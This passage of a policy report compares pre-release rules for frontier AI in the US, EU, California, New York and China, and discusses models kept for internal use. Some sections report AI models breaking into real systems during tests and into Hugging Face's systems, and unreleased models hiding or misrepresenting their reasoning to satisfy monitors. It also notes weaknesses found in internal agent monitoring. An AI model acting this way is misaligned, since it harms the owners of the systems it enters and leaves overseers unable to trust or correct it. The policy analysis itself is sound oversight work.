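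Some members of Congress would go further. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, told Nolan's newsletter that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

### A benchmark for hacking alone

In response to the complaint that the benchmark ignores dangers other than hacking, the White House says it never meant to examine every new model. Hacking is also a sensible place to start, since testers can measure it fairly well and software companies can repair flaws within weeks. CAISI can look at other dangers because its agreements do not depend on the benchmark.

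The framework may cover more than the order does. Axios' account uses the phrase "national security risks", which could include biological weapons, but without a definition, outsiders can't tell whether officials use it that way.

Even for hacking, a benchmark of skill does not measure what a model will do on its own initiative. Several models broke into real systems during tests in the summer of 2026, and two models with the same score could differ greatly in how likely they are to do this. That difference matters to a government deciding who should get the models first.

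### Companies that have seen the rules

Three leading developers commented on the draft framework, and a few more companies heard about the final version. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports the coalition's complaint that this limited access entrenches the biggest laboratories and leaves other developers uninformed. A smaller developer cannot plan for a month-long review if it does not know what would trigger one. Nolan writes that some developers of open models fear customers may come to regard reviewed models as "government-approved" and avoid models that the framework leaves out.

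In August the administration replied that it was talking to "many more" companies than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The disadvantage for companies outside those talks is limited for now, since a company far behind the frontier has nothing to submit. The disadvantage would matter more to a start-up about to reach the frontier, or to a hospital network that wanted to become a trusted partner but did not know how to apply.

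Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking for favouritism. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner describes a hypothetical case in which officials give one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the other. No evidence of such abuse has come out, but the public would have no way of finding out if it happened. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, adds that the unpublished framework leaves unclear whether companies may share models with foreign governments. That question soon mattered in Britain, where AISI temporarily lost access in the autumn.

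The government can keep the benchmark and the partners' names secret and still publish how long a review lasts, which offices take part, who may use the model and how a company can object to a decision. Publishing these details would give a small developer most of the information it needs without helping a foreign hacker.

### How voluntary the review is

Conner calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, and most of the evidence comes from June 2026. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, though Altman publicly called the request "bad news". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank generally friendly to the technology industry, likewise says the order establishes a de facto system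 of involuntary approval.

Conner thinks the action against Anthropic starkly contradicted the order. It probably did not contradict the order legally, because the licensing clause limits only section 3 and the department relied on export-control law. The practical complaint is stronger, because OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a competitor and had no written framework to consult. The government did not complete one until five weeks later. OpenAI may have agreed willingly, but a company in its position would have had good reason to agree even if it was unwilling.

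Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute predicted that the system would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's. His comparison is partly fair. Companies could read Biden's reporting rules, and officials could not use them to delay a release. Trump's order formally requires nothing of companies, but a request from his administration delayed the launch of GPT-5.6.

Other critics think the review is too easy to avoid. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to identify a risk. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Fortune (2026), objects to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomes the voluntary approach as a step in the right direction, but worries that the government would use vague criteria to choose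 models for scrutiny.

These complaints are compatible, because the pressure to cooperate differs between companies. A large developer with government contracts and foreign customers has a lot to lose by refusing, while a new company with neither could refuse without losing much. The government may also know much less about what the new company's model can do.

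## What the law requires before release in the European Union, US states and China

The American federal review is voluntary, but a developer must follow the laws of the places where it offers its model. The European Union and California require frontier developers to assess a model's dangers and report on them, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. All three let the company decide whether to release the model. China requires a company to get clearance before it opens a generative AI service to the public, and its officials look mainly at the content the service will generate.

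### Notice and testing in the European Union

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has placed extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The first is to notify the European Commission. *Article 52* (European Commission) sets the deadline at two weeks after the model meets the compute threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. *Recital 112* in the Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya) explains that companies know early that a model will cross the threshold because they plan large training runs and set aside the computing power in advance. The Commission can therefore hear of a model months before its release.

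The developer must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, reduce the risks it finds and protect the model from theft. These duties, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, cover risks from a model's development as well as its release. The developer must also keep technical documents, including test results, ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Developers who publish their weights under an open licence are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but the European Commission's *Article 53* does not extend that exemption to models with systemic risk. The White House framework of August 2026, by contrast, reportedly excludes open models.

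The Act does not specify how much testing is enough, so most developers turn to a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they meet the Act's duties by other adequate means. Most of the relevant companies have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta refused to sign in 2025.

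### The framework and the model report

The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, calls for two documents from each company. The framework describes how the company manages risk in general, and the model report describes how it applies that method to a particular model.

A company must finish its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days. During training the company runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of computing. Before release it carries out a full assessment:

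1. It identifies the model's risks. Four are compulsory: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation of people.
2. It analyses each risk, with tests that draw out at least as much ability as a likely attacker could.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a margin for mistakes such as weak elicitation.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards or restricts the release, and starts again.

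The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. Outside evaluators must take part unless the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early and could not find anyone qualified.

The company may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable by criteria it writes itself. It divides each risk into tiers, based mostly on what a model can do, and explains which tiers it will tolerate and why.

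The model report must state that reasoning and the conditions under which it would stop being true. It must also include the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. The samples help a reader tell whether the model failed at a task or the testers' software broke. The company must also attach any reports from outside evaluators that confidentiality allows, and describe how it expects to develop the model over the next six months.

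The company must give the AI Office the report by the day of release. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, it can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim version with its reasons for releasing the model. The public may see much less, because companies publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

### What the AI Office can enforce

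For the first year, the AI Office could ask questions but not impose penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate developers, order them to correct problems and fine them, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. It can demand documents under the European Commission's *Article 91*, and it can demand access to a model to run its own tests. It can also restrict or withdraw a model.

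Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the company breaks the rules, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. The company has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

Days before these powers began, the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The law was published on 24 July as Regulation 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and entered into force three days later. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the original proposal delayed duties for high-risk uses of AI but did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. The final law also gave the AI Office sole supervision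 of AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). An example is a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model.

The AI Office says it will try informal "technical compliance dialogues" first and use its formal powers if those fail. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure channel for whistleblowers but no case against a developer. No fine or formal order against a frontier developer appears to have followed by early December. Four months is a short time for an investigation. Companies may also be correcting problems in the dialogues to avoid one, but outsiders cannot tell whether they are because the dialogues are private.

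Staffing may limit the office more than the law does, because it needs enough people to read model reports that can contain hundreds of pages of test results. When the Code came out, the experts who had led work on the safety chapter wanted the office's AI safety unit to have 100 people, and to hire faster and pay better, as Britain's AISI does. A later report by the group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, found the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

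### California's published promises

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from frontier developers. Like the EU's Code, it calls for a general framework and a report on each model, but developers publish both on their websites instead of sending them to a regulator.

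Only large frontier developers need a framework. It must explain how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The law, as reproduced by ETO AGORA, defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes such as cyberattacks without meaningful supervision, or escaping control. The list does not include manipulation, which is one of the EU's four compulsory risks.

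SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it writes, but sets no minimum standard for that framework. Before the law took effect, a company that broke its own safety policy mostly risked embarrassment. Now California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The same penalty applies to missing documents and to materially false statements about compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

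The report on a new model is due "before, or concurrently with" its deployment. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and outsiders' role in them. A system card can serve as the report. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe the kind of information removed and keep the full version for five years.

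Under the law, a company "deploys" a model when it lets any third party use it, so a limited release counts. The definition excludes access given mainly to evaluate or develop the model, which lets outside testers work before the report is due. Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue must also publish a report, but the law sets civil penalties only for large developers, so smaller ones face no fine under it if they fail to publish.

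### New York's version

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. She objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced the text with one much closer to California's and removed the ban on deployment.

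The amended RAISE Act still requires a published framework and a report at or before release, with similar rules on redactions. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York adds a regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026) in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large developers have to register with the office, which will publish a list of those that have. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. Under the amending bill, as summarized in PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or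 run a frontier model in the state without a current registration and payment of its share of the office's costs. The registration covers names, addresses and owners, and officials do not approve the model.

The new office could make New York's law stronger than California's over time, because it can add detail without going back to the legislature, but it could also do very little. A company planning a release in early 2027 has to follow the law without yet knowing whether the office will strengthen it.

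### Federal attempts to override the states

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's criticism of "50 discordant" state standards. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act later that month.

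An executive order does not by itself cancel a state law. Opponents would need a federal law that overrides it or a court ruling against it. California's SB 53 includes a clause under which it does not apply where federal law takes precedence. The order had not displaced SB 53 by November 2026, when the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* still offered advice on implementing the law.

The complaint about inconsistent laws is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. New York rewrote its law largely to match California's, so a company can use much of the same paperwork in both states. The complaint would grow stronger if New York's new office wrote very different rules, or if other states did not follow California's model.

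### Clearance in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include most public chatbots. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state.

China's "filing" procedure works as an approval. A company applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It submits its security assessment, information about its training data, a list of blocked keywords and the questions it used to test the model. Officials test the model themselves, and the national office reviews the case. The company opens the service to the public once the regulator has registered it. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

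*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which a national standards committee published in February 2024, sets out what the assessment should examine. It lists 31 risks, most of which concern content. They include calls to overthrow the state or split the country, discrimination, and violations of privacy or business secrets. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks and draws at least 1,000 of them for a test, in which at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of another set that it ought to answer, which includes questions about China's political system and history. This limit stops a company from passing by making its model refuse every sensitive question. A national standard with the same general approach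 came into force in November 2025.

These pass marks suit a regulator that wants to control what millions of people read, but they would be far too low for tests of dangerous capabilities. A chatbot can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, but a model that gave working instructions for a biological weapon even once in 1,000 answers would be a serious problem.

China's 2024 requirements told developers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to misuse for malware and for biological or chemical weapons, but set no tests for these risks. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (September 2025) discusses loss of control and weapons at greater length, but it is guidance and does not make tests of hacking or weapons skills a condition of clearance. China already has a working procedure for stopping a service before launch, so it could add such tests more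 easily than Europe or California could create an approval system.

The Interim Measures also do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory that publishes a model's weights but runs no chatbot therefore probably does not need clearance, although its model may be harder to recall than one available only through a chatbot.

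### One model, four places

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a Californian company with annual revenue of €20 billion approves a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. The company plans to give a few American software companies access to the model on 2 August so they can fix their products, and to release it to everyone on 1 September. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so suppose also that the company has found a Chinese partner willing to apply for clearance.

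The company knows on 1 March that the model will exceed the European threshold, so it must notify the Commission by 15 March. If it has signed the Code and this is its first such model, it must finish its framework by 12 April. The limited release in August does not put the model on the European market, so the model report is due on 1 September, or 22 September if the company sends an interim report first.

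California's deadline comes a month earlier. The software companies will be using the model rather than evaluating it, so the limited release counts as deployment and the AI company must publish its report by 2 August. It needs a second report in September only if it has substantially modified the model. New York's law follows California's closely, so the same date probably applies if any of the software companies use the model in New York.

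In China, the partner has to apply well before September. If the regulator has not finished by then, the service opens in the other three places and stays closed in China.

| Place | What the authority receives | When, in this example | Must it approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Notice of the model, the company's framework and a model report with test results | Notice by 15 March. Framework within five business days of its completion. Report by 1 September, or 22 September after an interim report | No |
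| California | No special filing at release. Officials can read the framework and report on the company's website | By 2 August | No |
| New York | Registration with names, addresses and owners. The framework and report are on the company's website | Registration before operating in the state. Report probably by 2 August | No |
| China | Security assessment, information on training data, blocked keywords, test questions and a chance to test the model | Before the service opens to the public | Yes |

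If the company ignored its duties, the Commission could fine it up to €600 million. California could seek $1 million for each violation. A company of this size earns that in under half an hour, so the publicity and the lawsuit would hurt it more than the fine.

### Companies that assess themselves

The most common criticism of the European and American laws is that the company sets the standard, tests its own model and decides whether the model has passed. A careless company can comply by writing an undemanding framework and following it.

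Supporters reply that a public promise is easier to enforce than a vague legal duty to be safe, and that outsiders can compare frameworks and shame the companies with the weakest ones. The legislature found that the major developers had already been writing such frameworks voluntarily, though not all reported consistently or in enough detail. SB 53 made this existing practice compulsory, which helped it pass. But SB 53 also lets a developer weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, so a developer could relax a rule and release a model weeks before explaining the change.

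The European Code is harder to evade because it demands methods that are at least "state of the art", requires outside evaluators in most cases and gives a regulator the unredacted results. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, judged that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". The AI Office would still have trouble proving that a company's standard was too low, because there is so little agreement on what good practice is. Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier developers' practices often do not fit established risk management, and that most organisations do not systematically examine how people could misuse their models. The office can more easily show that a company skipped a step than that it made the wrong decision.

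Independent checks would address much of the criticism. A bill in the New York State Senate would require large developers to hire a third party each year to verify that they follow their frameworks, though this would not identify companies whose frameworks require too little. Governor Newsom's recommendations of November 2026 would bring independent testing to California.

Some critics think California's law was too weak from the start. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that industry lobbying then weakened its successor, SB 53, which lost safety and liability provisions. SB 53 also did not cover the break-ins by OpenAI's models in 2026, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. However, Newsom would probably have vetoed a stricter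 bill again.

### Reports that arrive with the model

California lets a developer publish its report at the same time as the model, and the European report can come three weeks later. Neither rule gives anyone time to read the report and object before release. This may be tolerable for a closed model, but it defeats much of the report's purpose for a model with open weights, because thousands of people could have downloaded the model in the example by 22 September.

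In the European Union, the Commission knows about the model from March, and the AI Office can raise concerns in its dialogues with the company long before the report is due. The interim report also contains the most important part, the reasons for going ahead. A report can also help with the next model, because the company has to describe what it plans to build. California has no equivalent of the March notice, so its officials may not learn of a model until the public does.

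A simple improvement would be to require the full report a few weeks before an open-weight release and keep the present deadline for closed models. This would delay only the releases that nobody can reverse. Developers of open models would rightly object that this puts them at a disadvantage, but their releases expose the public to a risk that closed models do not.

### The burden on developers

Writing these reports takes skilled people away from other work, including safety research. The European experts who drafted the Code assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, all with large budgets. But they warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations might cover hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it. Their reply to the complaint about burden depends on that update. Smaller companies can already give less detail in their model reports.

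Because the laws overlap, complying with several of them is less work than it may seem. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample document for a fictional developer, draws on both the European Code and SB 53, so one framework can probably serve as the basis for both. Companies that already publish thorough system cards have also written most of the report that California requires.

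The Chinese procedure is a heavier burden in one respect, because a company cannot earn anything from the service while it waits, but it does not require the company to find out whether its model can hack into a power station.

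## Models used only inside the company that built them

Most duties in European and American law apply when a company releases a model, so a company that keeps its strongest model to itself can avoid many of them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one such model, which appears to be more powerful than Mythos 5. In August 2026 Anthropic's staff were using both models heavily for coding, generating data and long autonomous tasks. The company had no plans to release Model 2, and said it was one of the exploratory versions that it routinely trains and does not intend to release.

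Models that reach the public also spend time inside the company first. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. A rule that applies only at release does not cover those months.

### Fewer restrictions and no customers

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares in-house use with public use. A company that sells access to a model usually adds safeguards and limits the tools the model can reach. Because it knows its own employees, it accepts more risk and often gives them "helpful-only" versions. An in-house model may also be able to read private code, change experimental software, start training runs and give work to other AI systems. An employee with the right permissions could use it for a harmful purpose or cause damage with a badly written instruction.

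In-house models also change more often. Customers want a version that stays the same from week to week, but engineers can keep retraining an internal model on the company's own code, connecting it to new tools and making copies for different jobs. Each change may be small, and there may be no particular day when the company stops testing the model and starts relying on it, which is a problem for any law that requires an assessment "before deployment".

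When a public model goes wrong, customers complain, researchers investigate and journalists write about it. With an in-house model, outsiders usually learn only what the company tells them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work at the plants and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

Keeping a model in-house has safety advantages. Criminals cannot open an account, and the company can switch the model off without breaking anyone else's product. But these advantages mainly reduce misuse by strangers, and do less to prevent theft or harm that a model causes on its own initiative. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

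### AI that helps to build AI

AI companies use their models to write research code, run experiments and produce training data for the next model. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In September OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

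If a model used only inside the company was misaligned, or an attacker had tampered with it, it could distort safety research, put weaknesses into software or spoil its successor's training data. Such a model might also speed up progress so much that testers could not keep up. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (30 November 2026) describes this as a possible result of automation, but adds that progress could also slow down and that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

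Experts disagree about whether AI has begun to improve itself. When CSET's *When AI Builds AI* came out in January 2026, some observers thought it had, while others thought people were just using better tools. Anthropic's figures are evidence against the second view, but they come from the company itself and depend on what it counts as high-level supervision. Whichever view is right, governments have good reason to ask for these figures, because companies hold almost all of the evidence.

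### When in-house use counts as entering the European market

Andrš argues that companies cannot assume a model they keep in-house is outside the EU AI Act. Whether the Act covers such a model depends on a few phrases in the Act and its preamble.

The EU AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a working tool built around a model, such as a coding assistant. Article 2 covers companies that place AI systems on the market or put them "into service", which under Article 3 includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Pistillo concludes that the Act can cover a coding assistant that a company builds only for its own staff in Europe.

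But the duties that matter most here, such as adversarial testing, apply to models, and Article 2 of the EU AI Act mentions general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. Under Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, however, a company that builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo works, argues that this covers most in-house frontier models, because companies connect them to tools and give them permissions before staff use them.

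The same recital makes an exception for a company that uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided they are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only summarises meetings would probably qualify, but one that writes much of the training data for a chatbot sold in Europe probably would not. The developer could still argue that it could have built the chatbot without the model. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but do not create duties, so a company could also challenge the whole argument in court.

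Two exclusions for research complicate matters further:

- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a system into service or on the market. Apollo Research thinks this covers only the work before any deployment, internal or external.
- Article 2(6) excludes systems that a company develops and uses for the sole purpose of scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this protects a model built to study deception, for example, but not one that speeds up commercial development.

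A developer could reply that designing the next model is scientific research in any ordinary sense. Whether this argument holds would matter a great deal, because companies most want their internal models to do this work.

Whether the EU AI Act applies also depends on where the model is used. If a Californian company's engineers use a model only in San Francisco, that is hard to call "own use in the Union". Pistillo examines another phrase, which extends the Act to foreign companies when people use an AI system's output in the EU. Software that an in-house model wrote for European customers might count as such output.

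The law is clearer for a model that the company plans to sell in Europe later. The company must assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, including during development, so this duty also covers the months of in-house use. The main uncertainty is about models like Model 2 that may never go on sale.

Even if the Act covers such a model, the AI Office may not learn much about it. The Code of Practice requires the detailed model report when a company places a model on the market. For purely internal models, Kwon and Casper expect the office to receive mainly the company's general safety framework. The Commission could argue that a model also needs a report if it counts as being on the market under Recital 97. Settling this in the Commission's guidelines would help both companies and the AI Office.

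### What companies must tell California

California's SB 53 mentions internal use directly. It requires three things of large frontier developers:

- The published safety framework must explain how the company handles catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.
- The company must review its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a frontier model or "use it extensively internally".
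- Every three months, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing.

The report on an individual model is still due only when the company gives a third party access, so California could receive several summaries that cover a model like Model 2 while the public gets no report on it. The compute threshold also applies, so the state may not be told about an efficient internal model that falls below it.

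Quarterly summaries are more than most governments get, but Kwon and Casper identify two weaknesses. Officials don't receive the test data behind the summaries and cannot independently check them. The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose between reports.

Anthropic's figures show how much can change between quarterly reports. The share of research work that AI did with little supervision grew from 1% to 26% over five months. If it grew by the same percentage each month, it would have reached about 7% after three months. A company that reported 1% at the start would have reported about 7% a quarter later, and the share would have reached 26% a month before the next report was due.

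### The words that matter in New York

New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same provisions. Kwon and Casper analysed it in January 2026, two months before Governor Hochul signed the final amendments, and found that the Act's scope depends on three expressions.

In New York, as in California, a company does not "deploy" a model that it keeps in-house, so it does not have to publish a report on it. The company must review the risks of internal use only if it uses the model "extensively", which neither state defines. The law does not specify whether this depends on the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the results. Five engineers relying on a model for a year to design its successor looks more important than a hundred trying it for an afternoon, but it is unclear whether either would count as extensive use.

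The third expression limits the law to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". A company whose staff and computers are all in California could use a model internally without coming under the law, but the law might apply if the company had even one engineer in a Manhattan office.

New York has an advantage over California because its new office can write rules. For example, the office could define extensive use as any use in training another frontier model. Because companies register with the office, the state also knows which ones to ask, though not which models they have. California has no such register, but it protects employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report concerns. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law. This is a serious omission because staff may be the only people who know that a summary is wrong.

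### Proposals in Washington

The federal government has no comparable rule. The review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, and its timing is counted back from a limited release. Kwon and Casper also examined the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would let officials request a developer's code, training data and model weights, but its main sanction is a ban on deployment, which it defines as giving access to someone outside the company. A company with no plans to release a model could ignore the ban. Officials would also have to know which developers to ask, and they would have few signs that an in-house model exists.

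A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems develop other AI systems, and would let federal evaluators request companies' internal figures. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the bill responds to a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for help developing ways to pace automated AI development. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* also recommends transparency requirements in law and a CAISI budget of at least $84 million a year. More figures would not help the government much without enough staff to analyse them.

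Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made its own proposal in October, which would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). ARI had already set out one such system in its August blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). The blueprint counts internal use as deployment, so the same safety standards and government examinations would apply whether or not a company sold the model. It covers companies that have started at least one training run of 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

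These companies would file confidential quarterly reports, much as listed companies report to investors. The reports would include the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of that work's results that a person checks. The companies would also have to report any major change in the automation of their research within four business days of discovering it, which would solve the problem of the missing 26%.

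The share of a model's changes that people check is useful to know because it affects the chance of finding harmful ones. Suppose a model makes 1,000 changes to a company's training software and five of them are harmful. If reviewers check a random tenth of the changes, there is a 59% chance that they see none of the five (0.9^5). If they check half, the chance falls to about 3%. These figures assume that reviewers recognise any harmful change they see, which may become less likely as models improve.

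In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, ARI (2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked for mandatory, independent audits and more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally". An examination before internal use would be a much greater burden than a quarterly report, because researchers might have to wait for permission to use their own work. But the wait need not be long, since Anthropic delayed wide internal use of Mythos Preview by only 24 hours for its own review.

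### What developers could disclose

The laws do not specify what a useful report on internal use should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list. The proposal covers models that are also on sale if the company uses them for sensitive work such as AI research, training or safety tests.

| Subject | Examples of what a company would disclose |
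|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model relates to public ones, its scores on tests of AI research skill, any large jump in a field such as hacking, and its share of the company's internal computing |
| Use | The kinds of task it does, how long it works without human guidance, and how much of its work on training systems an expert reviews |
| Mitigations | How the company monitors and restricts the model, whether it has tried to defeat those safeguards, and the results of tests for misalignment |
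| Governance | Forbidden uses, roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are, and what the company will do if the model behaves worryingly |

Each kind of disclosure has its own risks. Figures on computing could reveal a company's strategy, and if they showed a big shift towards internal use, they could push rivals to automate faster. A description of the model's tasks might give competitors ideas, and admitting that it works with little supervision could bring bad publicity. Details of safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model get around them. Information on who has access could help a spy decide whom to approach, so it is sensible to disclose how many people have access and how senior they are, but not their names.

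Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish short summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders under confidentiality agreements. They suggest new test scores after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Companies already publish some of this information. Anthropic has said that Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive on average, and OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding model to monitor and debug a training run.

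Outsiders can also find problems that a written report would miss. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A company unaware of such weaknesses could report in good faith that its monitoring works.

### Whether to keep the strongest models in-house

By November 2026 some people at the leading companies were asking whether their best models should ever be released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to satisfy the people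 monitoring them.

Some staff thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another option was to keep future frontier models in-house and let the public benefit through products in science, mathematics and business. There is some precedent for this. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the public got the proof without access to the model.

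OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It had already delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security.

Anthropic is right about the main point, which is that cancelling a release does nothing to protect the company's own systems from a model that hides its reasoning from the people monitoring it. The model may also still help to build the next one. Keeping a model in-house is safer only if the company also limits what the model can do there, and it would leave the most powerful tools with a few companies.

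Existing law may give a company one more reason to keep its best model private, if releasing the model means filing reports and risking delays while using it internally requires only a confidential summary. Lost sales are a strong reason to release the model, but a company can also earn money from it indirectly by using it to build better products. In Europe, the law might still apply to such a company, because the exception in Recital 97 would not cover a model that is essential to a product on sale.

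Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice brief, that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as public releases. Governments also use models out of public view, and President Trump wants American national security agencies to use the most advanced ones more widely. California would normally require a report when a developer first supplied such a model to an agency, but the report would not cover what the agency did with it. The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A regulator inside the government may also be reluctant to investigate an intelligence agency, so legislatures and courts would have to provide much of the oversight.

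### Trade secrets, security and research

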